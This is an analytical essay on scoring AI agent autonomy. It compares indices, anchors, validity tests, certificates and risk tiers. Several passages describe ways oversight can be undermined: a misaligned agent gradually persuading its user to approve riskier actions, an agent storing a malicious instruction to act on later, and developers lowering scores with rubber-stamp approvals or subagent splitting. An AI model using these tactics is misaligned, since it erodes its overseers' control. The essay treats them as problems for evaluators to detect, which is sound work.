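Low scores affect the index so much that a few test items can decide the ranking. Agent A recalled 2 of 20 facts in the memory test. If it had recalled 4, its index would have risen to 0.542, above Agent B's. Raising its environmental coupling from 0.9 to 1 would have increased its index only to 0.468.

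If Agent A had recalled none of the facts, its index would have been 0, whatever its other scores. An evaluator could replace the zero with a small number, but the index would then depend on the number chosen. A memory score of 0.01 gives an index of 0.26, and 0.001 gives 0.14.

Zeros are a serious problem for the AAI-Index because its two lowest levels, AAI-0 and AAI-1, require a self-revision score of exactly 0, so every agent at these levels must have an index of 0. Chojecki illustrates the index with synthetic scores for four types of agent, but reports positive values for two that have no self-revision. The table compares the published values with those the formula gives under the default weights, and with a plain average of the same scores.

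| Type of agent | Published index | Weighted geometric mean | Plain arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bot | 0.13 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Agent using a language model | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Self-improving agent | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Orchestrator of several agents | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even if the language-model agent's self-revision score were 0.005 before rounding, its index would be only about 0.21. Averaging over many simulated runs cannot explain it either, because the average of the runs' geometric means can never exceed the geometric mean of the average scores. Two of the published values match the arithmetic mean, but the other two match neither the arithmetic nor the geometric mean. Chojecki makes no claims about real agents from these numbers, but the mismatch is a good reason for anyone publishing an index to publish the calculation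 too.

The blog post *Formalizing Autonomy and Complexity in Agentic Systems* mixes multiplication and addition. Its autonomy score is the average of two parts. The first is (1 − s)(1 − i), where s is how specific the user's instructions are and i is how often a person intervenes. The second is how much of its own infrastructure, such as its data formats, the agent can define. The post scores an imagined autonomous software engineer at 0.65. If a person intervened at every step, i would be 1 and the first part would be 0, but the agent would still score 0.31 because of the second part.

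The post also shows why a geometric mean needs the root. It measures the overall complexity of an agent's decisions by multiplying their difficulties, each of which is below 1. One decision with a difficulty of 0.5 has a complexity of 0.5, while ten such decisions have a complexity of 0.001, so adding hard decisions makes the work look simpler. Taking the tenth root would bring the result back to 0.5. The problem doesn't show up in the post's worked examples because each contains a single decision.

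### Minimums and level gates

The strictest simple rule is to use only the lowest score:

index = min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Using the lowest score as the index gives Agent A 0.1 and Agent B 0.3. High scores on other dimensions can't make up for a low one, but Agent A's index would rise only if its memory improved. The index is also only as reliable as the single measurement that sets it.

Chojecki proposes a compromise for uneven profiles. An evaluator divides the lowest score by the median score, takes the square root, and multiplies the geometric mean by the result. Agent A's lowest score is 0.1 and its median is 0.7, so its index falls from 0.456 to 0.17. Agent B's index falls from 0.533 to 0.39.

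This adjustment can lower an agent's index when one of its scores rises. An agent with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 has an index of 0.283. If its middle score rises to 0.8, its geometric mean increases, but the median increases more and the index drops to 0.262. The unadjusted index never falls when a score rises, which is a good reason to prefer it.

Level gates replace the single number with a set of thresholds. If θᵢₖ is the threshold for dimension i at level k, then:

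level = the highest k for which xᵢ ≥ θᵢₖ on every dimension i

Chojecki uses gates to assign levels and reports the composite alongside them. AAI-2 requires at least 0.6 for autonomy and 0.5 for memory, and AAI-3 requires 0.75 and 0.7. On these two axes alone, Agent A just meets the AAI-2 threshold for autonomy but falls far short on memory. Agent B meets both AAI-2 thresholds and has more than enough autonomy for AAI-3, but misses that level on memory. (This treats the agents' recall scores as memory scores, although Chojecki's formula also counts how fast performance decays.)

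The composite affects the level only indirectly. To reach AAI-2, for example, an agent must keep at least 80% of its AAI-Index for 7 days while software interfaces change and nobody repairs it. Its index must also rise as it uses resources to improve itself.

Gates let an evaluator set a minimum for each dimension without deciding how much memory would make up for a lack of human independence. However, they require many thresholds. Chojecki sets 27 for AAI-2 to AAI-4, across nine axes, and leaves embodiment optional. Small differences near a threshold can also change an agent's level. An agent with a memory score of 0.69 misses AAI-3, just as one with a score of 0.51 does.

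Gates can also leave some agents without a level. An agent that revises itself slightly cannot be AAI-0 or AAI-1, because both require a self-revision score of 0. If its memory score is 0.4, it also fails AAI-2. Read literally, Chojecki's rules then give it no level, even if it scores 0.9 on everything else. Dropping the requirement that self-revision be exactly 0 would fix this.

### Averaging levels

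Combining scores on the Autonomous Agency Scale poses a different problem, because they are levels from 0 to 5 rather than measurements. Presgraves keeps each system's engaged and idle averages separate.

Merging them would make the ranking depend on how much each period counts. Claude Code averages 16/7 while engaged and 4/7 while idle, and ChatGPT averages 11/7 and 6/7. If e is the weight of the engaged average, the merged scores are:

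Claude Code: [16e + 4(1 − e)] / 7

ChatGPT: [11e + 6(1 − e)] / 7

Claude Code leads if e is above 2/7, and ChatGPT leads if it is below. Weighting the averages by time would make the order depend on whether people use the products for more or less than about 6 hours and 51 minutes a day. Presgraves considers the right weighting an open problem.

A geometric mean would be even less suitable. Four of the six systems (Manus, Claude Code, Siri and ChatGPT) have at least one Level 0 rating while idle, so all four would score 0, but only because Presgraves numbered the levels from 0. If the levels ran from 1 to 6, the same ratings would give ChatGPT 1.67, Manus 1.51, Claude Code 1.37 and Siri 1.17.

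Even an arithmetic mean is only valid if the gaps between levels are equal. The levels are ordinal, which means that they have an order but no known distance between them. Suppose one system is at Level 2 on two dimensions, and another is at Level 1 on one and Level 3 on the other. Both average 2, but only because the mean counts the step from responding to a prompt (Level 1) to following a schedule (Level 2) as equal to the step from following a schedule to adapting to context (Level 3). If adapting to context is the bigger step, the second system should score higher. Presgraves acknowledges that nobody has established equal gaps, and NIST notes that the differences between successive autonomy levels may not be constant.

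As long as the dimensions have equal weight and share the same steps, no choice of step sizes can reverse the published order of two systems within the engaged ratings or within the idle ones. This is because, if one sorts each system's seven ratings from lowest to highest, the higher-ranked system's rating is at least as high at every position.

The distances between systems and any merged score are less reliable, because they depend on how many points each level is worth. If Level 4 counted as 10 points instead of 4, because acting on one's own initiative is a large step, Claude Code's engaged average would rise from 16/7 to 22/7. ChatGPT would then overtake it only if the engaged weight fell below 2/13, instead of 2/7.

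An evaluator can avoid assuming equal steps by using only the order of the scores. The European Commission's guide lists two such methods, the Borda count and Copeland's method. The Borda count gives each agent points for its rank on every dimension. Copeland's method compares agents in pairs, and the agent that leads on more dimensions wins the pair. Both methods produce a tie between Agents A and B, since each leads on two dimensions. They need no anchors, but they treat a lead of 0.01 the same as one of 0.6.

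### Moving an anchor

Chojecki claims that the AAI-Index is scale-invariant because normalization cancels out any change to an axis's raw values that preserves their order. If that were true in general, the choice of anchors would matter little.

Changing an axis's units or anchors keeps the ranking of agents by geometric mean the same in two limited cases. If an evaluator converts both the axis and its anchors from minutes to seconds, the scores stay the same, as they would under any combining rule. If the lower anchor is 0, moving the upper anchor multiplies every agent's geometric mean by the same factor, which keeps the agents in order, provided no score reaches the cap of 1.

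Moving the lower anchor of an axis can reverse the ranking of two agents even if their raw scores stay the same. For example, one agent might have raw scores of 0.9 and 0.3 on two axes, and another 0.5 on both. With anchors of 0 and 1, their geometric means are 0.520 and 0.500. If the evaluator moves the lower anchor of the second axis to 0.2, the 0.3 becomes 0.125 and the 0.5 becomes 0.375. The geometric means are then 0.335 and 0.433, so the agent with equal raw scores ranks higher.

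The same change reverses the ranking of the two example agents. If the lower anchor for environmental coupling rises from 0 to 0.2, Agent A's score on that dimension falls from 0.9 to 0.875, while Agent B's falls from 0.3 to 0.125. Agent A then has the higher geometric mean, at 0.453 compared with 0.429 for Agent B.

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to anchors in another way. In the two-axis example, the first agent still leads by 0.51 to 0.44 after the lower anchor moves. But if the upper anchor also drops to 0.5, the second axis covers a much narrower range, so every difference on it has a larger effect on the mean. The second agent then leads by 0.75 to 0.62.

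Linear rescaling also doesn't remove the effect of switching from ordinary units to logarithms, even though the switch preserves order. The agent with the 10-minute horizon would still score 0.09 in ordinary units and 0.5 in logarithms.

### How certain the index is

Chojecki recommends using the bootstrap to estimate sampling error. An evaluator draws new samples at random from the agent's results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the index for each sample. The spread of the recalculated values shows how much the index might have differed with other tasks.

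For each example agent, three of the scores rest on only 5 to 20 trials, so the agents' ranking is very uncertain. Agent A leads by 0.025 on the arithmetic mean, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.15. Agent B leads by 0.078 on the geometric mean, with a standard error of about 0.09. Either lead could easily be due to chance.

In Agent A's geometric mean, nearly 90% of the estimated error variance comes from memory, because the mean magnifies errors in low scores. When an evaluator bootstraps by drawing 20 answers from a set in which only 2 are correct, about one sample in eight contains no correct answers, so its geometric mean is 0. Agent A's bootstrap results would therefore include a large cluster at 0, well below the rest, and an average with a standard error would describe them poorly.

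Confidence intervals also leave out the effect of the evaluator's choices. The evaluator could reasonably have chosen different caps, test lengths and resource lists for the eight scores. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these at a time, with equal weights throughout. Each pair gives Agent A's index first and Agent B's second.

| Choice | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
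| Original scores | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| Cap of 20 uninterrupted actions instead of 50 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Cap of 100 uninterrupted actions | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.40 / 0.45 |
| 10 distracting steps instead of 30 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.47 / 0.60 |
| 60 distracting steps | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Memory test after 1 day instead of 7 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.60 |
| Memory test after 30 days | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
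| Whole code repository counted as one resource class | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.61 |
| Resources actually changed instead of those allowed | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.37 / 0.53 |

Four of the eight changes put Agent B ahead on the arithmetic mean. Only the 30-day memory test puts Agent A ahead on the geometric mean, because Agent A's very low memory score outweighs most of the other changes.

Chojecki asks evaluators to publish their anchors, keep them fixed while agents compete on a leaderboard, and report how much the index changes with different anchors and with equal weights. Fixing the anchors in advance stops an evaluator from choosing ones that favour a particular agent. But two evaluators who fixed different memory tests in advance, one of 1 day and the other of 7 days, could still publish opposite rankings by arithmetic mean.

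## Whether the number measures one thing and can guide decisions

Even if two evaluators agreed on every test, anchor and weight, their score might still not measure autonomy. It would then have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues apply a social science measurement framework to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They distinguish a broad concept with all its competing meanings, the precise definition an evaluator adopts, the instrument that puts the definition into practice, and the resulting measurements. They argue that AI evaluators often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. For example, a team might start counting an agent's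 uninterrupted actions before deciding whether approval from another AI is an interruption. The team then has no definition to check the count against.

To find out how common such gaps are, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 reviewers assess 445 papers that introduced tests of language models. Of these, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

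### A common cause or a defined total

Anyone who builds an autonomy index has to decide whether autonomy is a common cause of the dimension scores or a total defined by them. If it is a common cause, a single property raises all the scores together, as heat raises the readings of both mercury and alcohol thermometers. A total is more like a consumer price index, which makes sense even if rent and bread prices don't rise together and no hidden property lies behind them.

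If the dimensions share a common cause, removing one leaves the others measuring the same property, only less precisely. But if the index is defined as the total of its dimensions, removing one changes what the index measures, just as removing rent would change what a price index measures.

If autonomy is a common cause, the dimension scores should correlate in a particular pattern. A dimension's loading is its correlation with the common cause. If nothing else makes the dimensions vary together, then

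correlation between two dimensions = loading of one × loading of the other

Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for human independence, 0.8 for goal persistence, 0.7 for cross-session memory and 0.6 for environmental coupling. Independence and persistence should then correlate at 0.72, and memory and coupling at 0.42. The product of these two correlations is 0.30. The other two ways of pairing the four dimensions must give the same product (0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56). If scores from real agents gave three clearly different products, a single common cause could not explain the correlations.

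Factor analysis extends this check to any number of measures and estimates how many common causes are needed to explain the data. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one general ability. A similar study of autonomy would need to run the same tests on dozens of deployed agents. Even with 30 agents, the number in the 2025 AI Agent Index, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73.

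Presgraves published ratings for only six systems, too few to show reliably how the dimensions are related. While a user is engaged, cognitive autonomy and temporal persistence correlate at 0.42 across all six systems, but at −0.41 without Airi, the companion program that Presgraves developed. The other five systems also have identical ratings for social agency and identical ratings for self-awareness, so any correlation involving either dimension depends entirely on Airi.

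Strong correlations in a larger sample would not prove a common cause either. Bent describes how the dimensions of agenticness reinforce one another. Better memory lets a system model its environment in more detail, and a harder environment creates a need for better memory. Such links would make the scores rise together even without a common cause. If there is a common cause, it could be something other than autonomy, such as the strength of the underlying model or the size of the developer's budget.

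If an index is simply defined as the total of its dimensions, they don't need to correlate, but the choice of dimensions and weights still has to be justified. Wang and colleagues come closest to doing this for the Agency-Risk Index. They argue that autonomy calls for controls on what an agent may do, adaptability for monitoring of its behaviour, and continuity for oversight of what it stores. This is a good argument for scoring all three dimensions but a weak one for averaging them, because the average doesn't show which of these safeguards an agent needs.

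Wang and colleagues also call the three dimensions "orthogonal", but report no correlations between them. Some of their criteria overlap in wording. An agent that retains nothing between interactions gets 0 on three of the twelve criteria (memory architecture, operational continuity and knowledge integration).

The other scales have similar gaps. Chojecki illustrates the AAI-Index with synthetic scores, so the examples cannot show how the axes vary among real agents. Presgraves says that the seven dimensions of the Autonomous Agency Scale still need to be derived from earlier theory, and that nobody has established that they deserve equal weight.

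### Separating autonomy from capability

A valid score should agree with other measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and not merely duplicate measures of a different one (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. Most obviously, an autonomy index should not merely duplicate measures of capability.

An evaluator can test whether an autonomy score is distinct from a capability score by changing one thing at a time. If Agent A's owner starts requiring approval for every edit but keeps the same model, its autonomy score should fall and its capability score should stay the same. If the owner keeps the approvals and installs a stronger model, the capability score should rise and the autonomy score should barely change.

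The AAI-Index would fail a test of this kind. Its economic throughput axis measures how many tasks of acceptable quality an agent completes per dollar, so halving the agent's price doubles the raw score. If the lower anchor is 0 and the score stays below its cap, the composite is multiplied by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%, because the axis has a tenth of the total weight. Doubling the agent's autonomy score would raise the composite by the same amount. Chojecki calls the composite a measure of capability, so this is a flaw only if someone uses it to measure autonomy.

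Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but their proposed measure of autonomy depends on capability. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a threshold, a user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The evaluator sets the agent's autonomy level by how much help it needed to pass.

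Suppose the threshold is 80%. A strong agent succeeds on 85% of tasks alone, so it gets Level 5. A weaker one succeeds on 60% alone, 74% with approvals and 82% with advice, so it gets Level 3. Yet both might run in the same product that makes them consult the user at the same points. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs, while Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much user involvement the developer designed into the system.

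A good argument against fully separating autonomy from capability is that an agent needs some skill to act alone. An agent that gets stuck at the first error will need a person's help, whatever permissions it has. Bent counts error recovery as part of autonomy, and Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy.

A simple model shows when skill matters. Suppose an agent must stop for approval after every N actions, and each action has a probability f of causing an error that only a person can fix. The average number of actions before a person steps in is

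(1 − (1 − f)^N) / f

The table compares a weak agent, which needs help on 5% of its actions, with a strong one, which needs it on 0.5%.

| Approval required after | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actions | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 actions | 18 | 44 |
| 500 actions | 20 | 184 |

When the two agents need approval after every 5 actions, they look almost equally independent, because the approval rule determines how long each one runs. When they need it after every 500, the strong agent runs nine times as long as the weak one. Raising the limit from 50 to 500 hardly changes the weak agent's average, since it nearly always gets stuck before it needs approval. A count of uninterrupted actions therefore mostly measures how much an agent is allowed to do when supervision is tight, and how skilled it is when supervision is loose.

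The reply is right about how agents behave, but not about what their owners permit. An evaluator can avoid the confusion by reporting N and f separately. A moderate correlation between autonomy and capability doesn't count against an index, because people tend to give more capable agents more freedom. But the autonomy score should predict something that capability scores don't, such as how many faulty actions take effect before anyone sees them.

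### Agency relative to a frame

These tests assume that everyone agrees on what the agent is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, requires choices that the system itself doesn't settle. The paper calls a set of such choices a reference frame. It tries to show that each of four conditions philosophers have proposed for agency depends on such a choice.

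An agent must have a boundary. In an example Abel and colleagues borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, but whether a causal model identifies it as the source can depend on which variables the modeller includes.

An agent must have a goal, but an observer can attribute a goal to anything, even a rock rolling downhill, so some further principle has to rule out meaningless goals. An agent must also adapt, which can mean either that its output changes with its input or that the rule it follows changes. A program that follows a fixed rule adapts only in the first sense. The Agency-Risk Index has this ambiguity because it gives 2 points out of 3 for switching between predefined strategies, which some raters would regard as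 following a fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They make a convincing case that measuring agency requires such choices, but a weaker one that the choices are arbitrary, because the purpose of the measurement can narrow them. For example, an insurer that covers everything a company's agents do has good reason to draw the boundary around all of them. Abel and colleagues do not settle how to choose a frame, but they suggest that one could favour frames that help predict or explain what a system does.

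A quantity that depends on a frame can still be measured. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and physicists can convert between the two. But nobody has a rule for converting autonomy scores between frames.

Suppose a coding agent stops after every 5 actions for review by a second agent, and no person intervenes for 50 actions. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the reviewer can count as the coding agent's user. If it does, the coding agent scores 0.1 for independence, with a cap of 50 actions. If the evaluator instead treats both agents as one system, the score is 1. An evaluator should therefore report the system's boundary, who counts as a user, the assigned goal, and the tasks and period covered along with the score.

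### The dispute over levels of automation

Researchers who study how people work with automated machines have had a similar argument for more than a decade. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board recommended that the US Department of Defense, which it advises, stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how it and its operators work together. The division of work can also differ between functions and change during a mission. For instance, a drone might navigate by itself while a person interprets all its camera footage. The board wanted designers to specify which cognitive tasks go to people and which to the machine, and to make the trade-offs visible.

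Defenders of levels can point to evidence that they predict how well people perform. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance when the machine worked, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm was clearest when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

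Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning suggested in 2018 that the field consider abandoning levels of automation as a guide to design, partly because little evidence from realistic workplaces supported them. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear in a nuclear power plant simulator.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the simulator study was not a proper test. They argued that it did not measure routine performance, assessed the operators' awareness in an unsuitable way, and may have had too little statistical power. Mica Endsley, another defender, had argued in 2018 that the level of automation remains a key decision in designing autonomous systems.

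The reply by Wickens and colleagues gives good reasons not to treat the simulator result as a refutation, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence from realistic work. Even the favourable experiments mostly compare more and less automation of the same task, so they don't support ranking a coding agent against a monitoring agent. They do show what evidence for a scale would look like, because the lumberjack effect is a specific prediction about what happens to people as the level of automation rises.

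### What certificates, tiers and limits would need

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent stays within that level. The outside body would then run private tests. A new tool or a different environment would require renewing the certificate.

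Such a certificate would be useful only if the tests predicted whether the agent will stay within its level once in use. The assisted evaluation cannot predict this, because it measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, not whether the agent will ask for help it doesn't need. An agent that can do every task alone might still be safe to certify at Level 3, but only if it reliably consults its user.

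Behavioural tests give limited assurance that an agent will consult the user when it should. If an agent did so in all 300 test cases that required it, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 consequential actions a month could take 100 of them without asking. A rule in the harness that blocks unapproved actions gives stronger assurance for the actions it covers. Feng and colleagues propose certificates but report no trial of them.

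Even a reliable certificate would be little help in judging risk. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs one approval to do the same. A safety framework might class only the Level 5 agent as dangerous because the Level 4 agent fails when tested without a user. But if a user can give that approval with a single click, the risks are similar.

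Wang and colleagues use the Agency-Risk Index to assign agents to tiers, with more frequent monitoring and stricter containment in higher tiers. This works only if the index predicts which agents cause more harm, or at least which ones benefit more from monitoring. In an evaluation on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, their monitoring system, MI9, detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two alternatives built from existing monitoring tools. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The results are some evidence for the monitoring system as a whole, but the evaluation didn't compare agents in different tiers, so it doesn't validate the index.

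A direct test would be to score a group of agents, monitor them all equally for several months, and then compare the number of violations in each tier. The usual practice of monitoring some tiers more closely would bias the comparison, because closer monitoring both catches more violations and prevents some. The index would also have to do better than a simple rule, such as monitoring every agent that can change production systems.

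Boddy and Joseph propose using measured agency to set insurance premiums, limits for particular industries, and a ceiling above which nobody may develop or deploy a system. Each use requires a different prediction. An insurer needs to know whether agency predicts claims after accounting for the agent's job and the money at stake. A regulator setting an industry limit needs to know the level of agency at which harm becomes unacceptable in that industry. Setting a ceiling to prevent catastrophe would require predicting events so rare that there may be no data to test the predictions on.

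Boddy and Joseph compare a ceiling on agency to emission standards and limits on nuclear material. But emission standards limit substances known to be harmful, while nobody has yet established how harm varies with measured agency, and it may not rise steadily. A limit on total agency could also penalize an agent for high goal persistence, which Boddy and Joseph want in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that their approach still needs empirical validation.

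The two example agents show how a total can hide differences in hazard. If Agent B had recalled 14 of the 20 facts in the memory test instead of 12, both would have an arithmetic mean of exactly 0.600. Agent A could break the company's software with a bad change to its code or dependencies. Agent B can change little, but it could stop looking for faults without anyone noticing for weeks, or store a malicious instruction and act on it much later. Restricting write access would help with Agent A, while Agent B needs checks on its memory and regular tests with simulated faults. A regulator, insurer or manager who saw only the total would have no reason to treat them differently.

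### Lowering a score without changing behaviour

Once a limit or a premium depends on a score, developers have a reason to lower that score. The easiest way is to add approvals that nobody takes seriously. Suppose Agent A's developer makes it ask permission before each batch of 5 actions, and the user always accepts. Agent A still makes the same edits, but if approvals count as interruptions, its human independence falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and its environmental coupling from 0.9 to 0, so its arithmetic mean drops from 0.6 to 0.25.

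Feng and colleagues worry that such rubber-stamping can happen without anyone intending it, because users who stop paying attention approve things they shouldn't. They also suggest that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually persuading its user to approve riskier actions. The agent would then gain freedom in practice while its score stayed low.

An evaluator can test whether users check what they approve by planting requests that a careful user should refuse. If users accept 57 of 60 such requests, the approval step stops only 5% of bad actions, and counting it as supervision would be misleading. The evaluator could require a minimum refusal rate before any approval lowers the autonomy score. The evaluator would have to hide which requests were planted and ensure that the planted actions would be harmless if accepted.

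Splitting an agent into subagents can have a similar effect. Agent A's longest task took 80 uninterrupted actions, which scores 1 because the count is capped at 50. If a coordinator divides the task among eight subagents that take 10 actions each, and the evaluator scores them separately, each gets 0.2. The developer could also give each of nine subagents access to one of Agent A's nine classes of resource. Each would score 0.1 for environmental coupling, although together they could change everything Agent A could.

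To prevent this, an evaluator should score the whole system from when a person hands over a task until a person next gets involved, and combine the permissions of all its parts. The monitoring in Wang and colleagues' MI9 already tracks how permissions pass from an agent to its subagents, so the necessary records can exist. This is harder when a task passes between agents from several companies, because no single company may have the full log.

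Chojecki's safeguards against gaming mostly target developers who want a high score. For example, evaluators change software interfaces without warning to test whether an agent's skill with tools is real, and undo an agent's changes to itself to check that they caused the improvement. These measures make it hard to fake an ability but don't reveal one that a developer has hidden. An index meant for both marketing and regulation would need safeguards against both inflated and understated scores.

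### An index or a profile with thresholds

Instead of an index, an organisation can use a profile, in which each dimension has its own threshold and reaching it triggers a particular control. Suppose it requires a weekly human review for agents that score at least 0.8 on human independence, regular inspection of stored notes for those with at least 0.5 on memory, and restrictions on changes for those with at least 0.5 on environmental coupling. Agent A would get the restrictions, and Agent B the weekly review and the inspections. With a single index and a threshold of 0.6, Agent A would get all three controls and Agent B none.

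Bean and colleagues support measuring the parts of a concept separately because it makes results clearer and easier to interpret. Of the tests they reviewed, 61% concerned a concept with several parts. Lassiter and Bent likewise organise their survey of metrics and benchmarks by dimension. A profile of separate scores also shows which high scores occur together, which an average does not. For example, broad write access is more dangerous when nobody checks the agent's work, so an organisation could add a stricter rule for agents that score high on both coupling and independence.

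The case for a single index is strongest if autonomy turns out to be a common cause of the separate scores. Bean and colleagues note that combining several measures of one concept can help when no single measure is adequate. If four scores measure the same property with independent errors of 0.1, their average has an error of 0.05. If they measure different things, averaging still reduces the error, but the resulting quantity may not matter to anyone.

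Separate thresholds also produce more false alarms than a single threshold. If each of four thresholds has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an acceptable agent, about 19% of acceptable agents will get at least one unnecessary control. One threshold with the same error rate would flag 5%. An organisation can reduce the problem by retesting borderline agents, though this takes more work.

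A profile also doesn't rank agents, so a manager with a hundred agents and enough staff to watch ten may end up combining the scores by intuition. An index would at least make the weights explicit, but the manager needs to rank agents by expected harm, which depends on stakes and reversibility as well as autonomy. The organisation could use its own incident records to estimate how much each dimension adds to expected harm, and set the weights accordingly. Until it has enough records, separate thresholds for each dimension are safer for deciding how to control a particular agent, because each threshold can be tied to a hazard that someone can name and check.
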